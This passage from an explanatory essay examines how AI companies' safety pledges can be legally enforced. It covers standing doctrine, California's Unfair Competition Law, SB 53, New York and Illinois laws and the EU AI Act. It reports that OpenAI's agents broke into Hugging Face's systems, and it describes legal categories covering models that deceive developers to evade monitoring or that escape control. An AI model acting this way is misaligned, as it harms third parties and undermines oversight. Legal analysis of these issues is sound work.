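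Judges have some good reasons for this approach. If anyone could sue over a harm that everyone shares, a company might have to defend the same case thousands of times, and courts would end up making policy that elected officials should make. International law can let any state complain about certain breaches partly because there are only about two hundred states.

### What federal courts require

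The leading case on standing in federal court is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The government had decided that a rule protecting endangered species did not apply to projects it helped to fund abroad, and a conservation group sued. Two of its members had visited the habitats of the Nile crocodile in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. They swore that they hoped to return, but they had no tickets or dates. The Supreme Court held that these "some day" intentions were not an injury that gave them standing.

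Congress wrote in the Endangered Species Act that "any person" could sue over a violation. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Constitution still requires a personal injury, and that Congress can't turn everyone's interest in seeing the government obey the law into an individual right. So Congress could not let every American enforce the Accord in federal court just by passing a law.

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) applied similar reasoning to private companies. A California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a TransUnion credit report suggested that he was on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people whose files contained the same kind of alert. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court let those people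 claim damages. By five votes to four, it held that the other 6,332 had no standing to claim damages for the equally careless alerts in their files, because nobody outside the company had seen them.

In the first version of the missed-audit example, the company's users are in much the same position as the 6,332, because the company did something wrong that could have hurt them but didn't. The hospital in the second version is more like the 1,853. The Court added that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if the harm is imminent and substantial. Users could seek an injunction on that basis, but they would have to show that a break-in was likely, and likely to affect them.

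A large organisation can try to show that some of its members would be harmed by estimating how many. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the Natural Resources Defense Council could challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting chemical, because an expert had calculated that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would get skin cancer as a result. Three years later the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from conservation groups, one of which had more than 700,000 members, because they had not identified a specific member who would be harmed. A group worried about AI would have a harder time than either, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk per person.

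A Hawaii resident named Hunt has already brought a case like this against OpenAI. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he wanted a court to keep the company's products out of the state until it could demonstrate the safety measures it had called for. That is about as close as a private citizen has come to suing an AI company to hold it to its own statements. Hunt alleged harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a federal judge found in September 2025 that he lacked standing. The judge rejected one of his five claims permanently and gave him three weeks to rewrite the others.

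### Public nuisance and special injury

State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, and the old claim of public nuisance covers harm to a whole community. A public official can sue to stop a public nuisance without having been harmed by it. A private person can sue only after suffering a special injury, one that differs in kind from everyone else's.

The rule goes back to an English case of about 1535 over a blocked road. Justice Fitzherbert gave the example of a man who digs a ditch across the highway. Everyone who has to take another route suffers the same inconvenience, and only the Crown may prosecute. But if a rider and his horse fall into the ditch at night, the rider may sue for his own damage.

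California's Civil Code has the same rule, and its courts have sometimes applied it strictly. In *Venuto v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1971), people who lived near a fibreglass factory alleged that its smoke had worsened their allergies and breathing problems. A state appeals court dismissed the claim because everyone in the area breathed the same air and the claimants had only suffered more from it. Later courts have been more willing to allow claims by people with physical injuries.

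The hospital in the second version of the example qualifies, like the rider in the ditch. The rival signatory that lost sales might also qualify, although competitors often lose such arguments. A user who is merely uneasy about an unaudited model does not qualify, and neither does a campaign group, unless the group finds a claim with an easier test.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

Campaigners now rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices. A court can treat a violation of almost any other law as a violation of this one.

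Until 2004 anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, and some lawyers abused this. A Beverly Hills firm called the Trevor Law Group sued large numbers of garages and restaurants over minor violations and offered to drop each case for a few thousand dollars. Its lawyers gave up their licences in 2003 while facing disciplinary charges. The next year 59% of voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" as a result of the practice. The state attorney general and some local prosecutors can still sue without having lost anything.

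A customer can sue over a small loss. In 2011 the California Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who had bought Kwikset locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the court let the suit proceed because the buyers said they wouldn't have paid for them without the label. A subscriber who chose an AI model because the company advertised outside audits could make the same argument. The argument would not work for someone who had never noticed the pledge.

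An organisation that buys nothing can sue by a different route, which the same court set out in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023). Aetna, an insurer, had adopted a policy to stop doctors in its network from referring patients to out-of-network providers. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors on how to respond. Two lower courts thought this was not a loss of money or property.

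The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because staff time costs money. Under its test, the organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and the practice must threaten that mission. The organisation must also have spent resources responding to the practice. Spending on the lawsuit or on preparing for one doesn't count, because otherwise any group could create standing by hiring a lawyer.

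Federal courts have ruled the opposite way. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the abortion drug mifepristone by groups of doctors who argued that the time and money they had spent opposing its approval gave them standing to sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". This explains why the recent nonprofit cases against AI companies are in a state court in San Francisco. Moving them to federal court wouldn't help the companies much, because a federal judge who found no standing would have to send an ordinary state-law case back to state court.

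Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small legal nonprofit, was the first to try this route. On 29 September 2026, the day executives were signing the Accord, it sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. LASST conceded that nobody had hacked its own computers, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. This shows one weakness of leaving enforcement to the victim, who may have commercial reasons not to sue.

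LASST's claim to standing closely follows the Aetna case. Its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That is fewer than the 200 hours in Aetna, but the California court set no minimum. It is less clear whether briefings on the legal issues, given by a group about to sue, were separate from preparing the suit. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

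LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's systems, directly or through its agents. It asks for no damages. OpenAI would have trouble objecting to the content of that order, since hacking is already a crime. Its best answer is probably that it did not act "knowingly", a term taken from the state's computer crime law, because it did not want its agents to do what they did. LASST responds by citing a California law, in force since January 2026, under which a defendant can't avoid responsibility by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That law removes one defence but doesn't establish that OpenAI acted knowingly.

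### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, which are all the companies that signed the Accord except Nvidia. The plaintiffs are the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

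According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want two injunctions. One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research that leads to more capable systems.

The case rests on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

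- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No statute bans most of these practices by name, so the plaintiffs need another basis for calling them illegal. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that they cite California's policies of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from intruders. Using nuisance this way is clever because a group that sued directly for public nuisance would need a special injury, while one that sues over a nuisance as an unfair business practice can argue that it needs only to have lost money or property.

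The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers each company's models pose, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The companies may answer that a group like the Alliance for Secure AI warns people about AI anyway. That answer would probably fail in California, because under the state's test the spending is expected to further the group's mission. A better objection is about causation. A group can plausibly show that it spent money because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it is harder to show what it has lost because of a superintelligence that Google has not yet built.

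Even with standing, the plaintiffs face a very difficult argument about the remedy. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks they have persuasive evidence of real problems with safety and control, but that this does not prove a court may suspend a whole category of technology. He also objects that they treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. People fly in aircraft and take medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty, because others test and monitor these products. This criticism is reasonable, but it assumes the testing is good, which is part of what the plaintiffs dispute.

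A freeze would also be hard to administer. A judge would have to decide whether a new model that is better at programming but worse at translation is "more capable," and keep making such decisions for years. California judges may decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to make complicated economic policy, and the companies will surely ask them to decline this one. A freeze would bind only these five developers, while their rivals in China and elsewhere carried on.

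The plaintiffs build much of their case on what executives have said about the dangers of AI. Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. These statements are warnings rather than promises, and news reports don't describe any claim that a company broke the Accord or an earlier joint pledge. In the missed-audit example, a group could ask for a far more modest order requiring the company to obtain the audit it had publicly called critical, and a judge could tell whether it had complied.

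The group would still need a legal theory. Private claimants alleging deception under this law generally have to show that they relied on the false statement, and a watchdog that has distrusted AI companies for years will struggle to show that it believed them. So it would probably argue instead that skipping the audit was unfair and that its staff had spent time warning schools and hospitals about the model. This is the most promising way for a private group to enforce a pledge on the public's behalf, but no court has yet tested it on an AI company's promise.

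The companies had filed no response by 13 November, and there was no reported ruling in early December. California filed its own suit under the same law four days after the nonprofits filed theirs, and the state does not have to argue that it diverted hours. The Florida Attorney General likewise sued OpenAI "in the public interest". Florida's statute left it to him to decide whether the case served that interest, and he decided that it did. A judge who is unsure about the nonprofits' standing may prefer to consider the states' cases.

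### Citizen suits

Lawmakers can deal with many of these problems in advance. When Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, it doubted that officials would always enforce the law against large employers, so it let citizens enforce it too. Under section 304, any person may sue a polluter for breaking an emission limit, or sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to do something the Act requires.

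The government gets the first chance to enforce the law. A citizen must usually give the polluter, the agency and the state 60 days' notice before suing. If the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court, the citizen can't bring a separate case, but may join the government's case if it is in federal court. If the government doesn't act, the citizen may ask for an injunction and civil penalties. The penalties go mostly to the US Treasury. The citizen gets no reward, but the judge can order the polluter to pay the citizen's legal fees.

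The Constitution still requires an injury, but a modest one is enough. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000), a company had repeatedly released more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed. The trial judge found no proof that this had damaged the river. The Supreme Court nevertheless let local people sue because they had reasonably stopped swimming and fishing there. It also held that a penalty paid to the government helps the claimant by discouraging the company from repeating the violation.

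A case about ExxonMobil's refinery and chemical plants at Baytown, Texas, shows the system's strength and its slowness. Two environmental groups sued in 2010 over thousands of unauthorised releases. Their members lived nearby and described flares, smoke and chemical smells. After appeals over which releases those members could have noticed, the judge cut the number of violations that counted from more than 16,000 to fewer than 4,000. He set the penalty at $14.25 million, and the full appeals court left it in place in December 2024.

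The groups could prove the releases because Exxon had to record and report them. This reporting duty is the biggest difference from the Accord, where the auditor reports to the company's own board. A citizen-suit law for AI audits would have to require companies to publish whether they had obtained an audit, preferably with the auditor's name and the date. Otherwise citizens could sue but would have no evidence unless a former employee talked to a newspaper.

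Proving injury would be a problem in federal court, because people near Baytown could smell the gas, but people cannot perceive that a model is unaudited. Congress might address this by requiring the company to tell its users whether an audit had taken place. Withholding information that a statute entitles someone to receive can be an injury, though after *TransUnion* the claimant probably has to show that the lack of it did some harm. Congress could also let a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, as the False Claims Act does for people who expose fraud against the government. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such a person has standing, because the injury is the government's and Congress has assigned them part of its claim. The former employee in the example would be well suited to bring such a suit. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that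 this part of the False Claims Act is unconstitutional for a reason unrelated to standing, so copying it carries some risk.

States have more freedom. Under California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, a business must warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone may enforce it "in the public interest" after 60 days' notice, without having been injured, and keep a quarter of the penalties. Businesses complain that this has created an industry of professional claimants and made warnings so common that nobody reads them. Lawmakers would have to consider the same danger with AI, because companies would publish a great many forms if that were an easy way to satisfy a duty.

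### Promises made for a charitable purpose

Some AI companies have also bound themselves through their legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. The law requires a charity's directors to use its assets for its stated purpose, and courts can stop them from using the assets for anything else.

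Humanity can't sue, however. A charity for stray dogs has no human beneficiaries at all, and a charity for everyone has too many. English and American law therefore gave the job to the attorney general, who acts for the public. For a charitable corporation, California's Corporations Code adds a short list of other people who may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name;
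- an officer or director;
- someone with a contractual, property or similar interest in the assets;
- a person whom the attorney general authorises to sue in the state's name, called a relator.

Directors may sue because they are likely to notice wrongdoing first. If they lost that right on leaving the board, their colleagues could easily defeat a suit by removing them. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), Debra Turner, a director of a San Diego foundation, had sued fellow directors over a settlement with the founder's disinherited son, and the board then didn't re-elect her. The California Supreme Court held that she could continue her case. The ruling protects a director who sues while in office, but it would do less for one who resigned in protest and thought about suing later.

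Ordinary donors usually have no claim because they have given the money away, but a donor who attached conditions to the gift may have one. In 2005, a California appeals court let a foundation sue over $1 million it had given for a professorship at UCLA, because the gift came with written conditions on who could hold the post.

Civic groups are not among those who may sue on behalf of the public, so they petition attorneys general instead. In September 2025 Public Citizen (2025) asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject OpenAI's plan to restructure. *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (Economic Security Project, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the deal he had since made with the company. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, which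 it put at no less than $180 billion. Bonta could decline to act, and no court would have required him to explain why.

### How *Musk v. OpenAI* ended

Elon Musk had a better claim to be heard than the civic groups because he had paid for much of OpenAI's early work. He gave about $38 million, which he argued was for a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. He said Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then turned the organisation into a business and enriched themselves. Musk also owned a competing AI company, as OpenAI repeatedly pointed out.

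Elon Musk's main claims against OpenAI at trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued that he had no standing, partly because he had donated through intermediaries. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go ahead in January 2026, and the trial took place in Oakland that spring.

In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge didn't have to follow the advisory verdict, but she accepted it and dismissed his claims. For the charitable-trust claim, he had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the breach. He filed his federal case in August 2024, and the jury decided that he already had enough information before August 2021. Musk said he would appeal.

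The result therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but it showed that a filing deadline can defeat even a claimant with standing, money and years of emails. Deadlines are a bigger obstacle when a company moves away from a promise gradually, because each step looks too small to sue over, and by the end it is too late to sue over the first. In the missed-audit example, the time limit would probably not run against someone who had no way of knowing about the failure. California's attorney general has ten years to bring most claims about charitable assets, which is longer than a donor has.

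### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California to restructure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI operated and held charitable assets there. On 28 October 2025, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The business became OpenAI Group, a for-profit company. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and received about 26% of the shares.

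Several of the promises concern safety directly. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation keeps a safety and security committee that can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

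These promises are much stronger than those in the Accord because they are definite and specify who decides. Unlike the Accord's signatories, OpenAI also got something valuable in exchange, since the attorneys general chose not to go to court to block the restructuring.

Who can enforce these commitments depends on the promise. The Foundation can replace the company's directors, and its committee can hold back a model, both without going to court. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal was made, so they would often be checking themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. The attorneys general can sue over a broken commitment, and they keep their ordinary power over charities regardless of the agreements. Shareholders have a limited claim under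 company law. Users, civic groups and the public received no promise and cannot sue to enforce the commitments.

Suppose OpenAI were the company in the missed-audit example. The agreements don't require an outside audit of every model, so Bonta and Jennings could not object merely because one was missing. They could ask whether the safety committee had reviewed the model and what its members knew. If the company's directors had skipped the audit to save money or to beat a rival to market, they would have broken the rule about considering only the mission. Board minutes would be the main evidence, and an attorney general can demand them before filing a case.

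Both officials are elected and have many other duties. EyesOnOpenAI's members think Bonta settled for too little. When he sued OpenAI in November 2026, he used consumer and nuisance law, perhaps because a break-in at another company is easier to explain to a judge than a board's state of mind.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose founding documents name a public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A public benefit corporation's directors must balance the stated benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

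Members of the public can't enforce the duty of a Delaware public benefit corporation's directors to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe people no duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

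Lawmakers set the 2% threshold because almost any business decision could have balanced profit and the public interest differently. Without it, a person with one share could challenge every decision, and investors would avoid public benefit corporations. But the threshold leaves enforcement of the public interest to the shareholders with the most money at stake in the company's profits. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, a 2% stake cost $10 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each held at least that much, but no consumer group did.

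A large shareholder who sued over a single missed audit would probably lose. The law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors who discussed the audit for an hour and decided to postpone it would usually be protected, but they are more exposed if they never discussed it. Shareholders can also vote to abandon the public benefit. Musk's xAI, which began as a Nevada benefit corporation, had dropped that status by 2024.

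Listing on a stock exchange makes the threshold far easier to reach. Anthropic set terms in November 2026 for a sale of shares on Nasdaq at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes. At $78, a little over 25,600 shares would be worth $2 million. A few pension funds or charities could easily hold that many together. But to sue on the company's behalf over a missed audit, they would generally need to have owned shares when the directors decided to skip it.

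## Laws that make companies follow their own safety frameworks

Anyone trying to enforce an AI company's safety pledge must usually rely on laws made for other purposes, such as advertising, nuisance or charity law. A legislature can instead make the pledge itself enforceable. The simplest way is to let each company write its own safety framework, as the Seoul commitments did, and make it illegal for the company to break that framework.

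California passed the first such law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord, and it took effect in January 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which would have required companies to test some models before release. In the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice but that not all of them reported enough. The law therefore mostly attached consequences to something the companies had volunteered to do.

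### Publishing a framework and following it

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. All six signatories of the Accord exceed that revenue threshold, but the law covers Nvidia only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model that large.

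A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its use of outsiders to assess risks. The legislature did not prescribe what those approaches should be, so a company could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it rarely uses outsiders.

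The framework needs to cover only catastrophic risks, which are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

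SB 53's requirement that companies "comply with" their own frameworks makes the biggest difference. Someone suing over a framework as a contract has to show a promisee, an exchange and an intention to be bound. Under SB 53, the state has to show only that the company didn't follow its framework. If the state and the company disagree about what the framework means, a judge decides. Until 2026, a company could settle such disagreements in its own favour.

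Companies can still change their frameworks, but they must review them every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law would therefore allow a change like Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, as long as the company explained it. It also sets no waiting period, so a company could apparently drop a safeguard the day before a release and not tell the public until 30 days later.

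Two further rules make it harder for a company to ignore its framework unnoticed. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, how it manages them or whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Unlike a consumer-protection case, a case under this second rule doesn't depend on whether the statement would have influenced a customer.

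In the missed-audit example, SB 53 does not require the company to do what it pledged in the Accord. Releasing the model without an outside assessment is a violation if the company's framework commits it to one before each release, but not if the framework lists outside assessment as something the company "may" consider. In both cases the company would have to disclose how little outsiders had been involved in the report it publishes with the model, so the public would not need a former employee to find out. The rule on false statements would also apply if the company announced that it was meeting the Accord's audit deadline when it wasn't, provided the announcement concerned catastrophic risk.

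### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
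- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The law's disclosure rules did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as Politico reported and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounted. Nobody was hurt, and an incident without actual harm can count only if the developer was deceived. This gap was partly deliberate. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists a late change that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

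On 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks. On 21 August OpenAI, which had not backed SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, asked California to extend the law. The change would require developers to monitor models still in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, though the gap in the law remains even if that is true. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes through in time.

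In the second version of the missed-audit example, the developer would have to report the break-in if patients were injured, but probably not if the hospital only lost money. The hospital could send its own report to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public but does not have to review them. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office will publish only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027.

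### Employees who report violations

SB 53 gives individual rights to one group, the employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer must not use a contract to stop them from telling certain people that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and must not retaliate if they do. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information, so the law also protects those who make an honest and reasonable mistake.

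An employee who suffers retaliation can sue personally. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay a winning employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

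SB 53's whistleblower protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to the press. It would not cover the former employee's disclosure to a newspaper in the missed-audit example. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although a company may use contractors for some of its testing. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

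### Penalties and who can seek them

A large developer that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the legislative analysis. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that wanted to launch ahead of a rival might well pay that, although it would also have to explain the violation to its customers and investors.

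Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The law gives users, rivals and campaign groups no right to sue, but this exclusive power covers only penalties, and SB 53 states that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. This leaves room to argue that private parties can sue over violations of SB 53 under California's Unfair Competition Law, which can cover violations of other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce federal rules on disclosing fees, even though Congress had repealed the customers' right to sue under those rules.

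A group that had lost money or property could therefore ask a judge to order a company to follow its framework. The company would argue that legislators meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. *Rose* weakens that argument, but no reported ruling has addressed it under SB 53.

### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had explained the model's missing safeguards by saying that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

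*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement to show that the model could not work on its own for long periods, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

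OpenAI's claim that its framework was ambiguous would help it more against a charge of making false statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false statements. A company that honestly misread its own framework has a defence if it told the public it was complying. A judge would have to decide what the text meant in February, and a clarification that OpenAI published alongside the model would carry limited weight.

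The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December, there was no report that the office had sued anyone under SB 53 or that a court had found a violation.

Bonta's November suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hacking incident seems to rest on laws older than SB 53. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and mention no claim under SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 per violation, a tiny fraction of SB 53's maximum. But the older laws apply regardless of what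 OpenAI put in its framework, and they let the state argue for a very large number of violations.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Davis Polk, 2026). They will also have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of identifying them, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027.

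The amendments brought the Act closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments replaced a definition of large developer based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general brings the cases, and the version agreed in December gave private individuals no right to sue.

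The main difference between New York and California is that New York has a permanent regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, can write detailed rules for AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's enforcement powers as broad. If companies exploit vague language in their frameworks, the office could respond with a rule, while California would have to pass a new law or win a case.

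Illinois went further in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This comes close to the Accord's third layer, but makes it a legal duty where the Accord uses "should". The duty begins on 1 January 2028, so a company that missed its audit in spring 2027 would not breach it.

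### Signing the EU's Code of Practice

The EU, by contrast, created legal duties first and then a voluntary code that sets out how to meet them. The AI Act, which applies in every member state, imposes these duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk, roughly the EU's term for frontier models, to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

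The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter requires a company to adopt a safety framework, follow it and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. The company must have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days.

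The legal duties apply even to companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets those duties. A company that has not signed must persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may ask other companies more questions.

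A signatory that skipped its external evaluation would lose the easiest way to prove that it had complied with Article 55 and would have to find another, but it would not be fined simply for breaking the Code. The AI Office may monitor whether signatories keep to the Code, and a company that gave it misleading information could be fined for that alone. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

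Consumer law adds another risk. Since 2005, an EU directive on unfair commercial practices has treated breaking a code of conduct as potentially misleading. The trader must have told customers that the code binds it, the commitment must be firm and verifiable, "not aspirational", and the practice must be likely to affect a customer's decision. An AI company that advertised its adherence to the Code and then skipped an evaluation would fit these conditions quite well. The Accord would be a much harder case because its commitments are worded with "should".

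### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict sales of the model in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million, which would be much harder to treat as a business expense than California's $1 million.

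If a company facing an order offers to take particular steps against a systemic risk, one of these powers lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter. A company that later broke its commitment would breach a formal decision. Neither SB 53 nor the Accord includes a similar power.

Downstream developers, who build products on another company's model, have a right to complain to the AI Office. For example, a French firm selling a medical assistant that runs on the unaudited model could send a reasoned complaint setting out the facts and the rules it thinks the developer has broken. But the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to open a case or give the firm a right to sue the developer for breaking the rules. To recover any money, the firm would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

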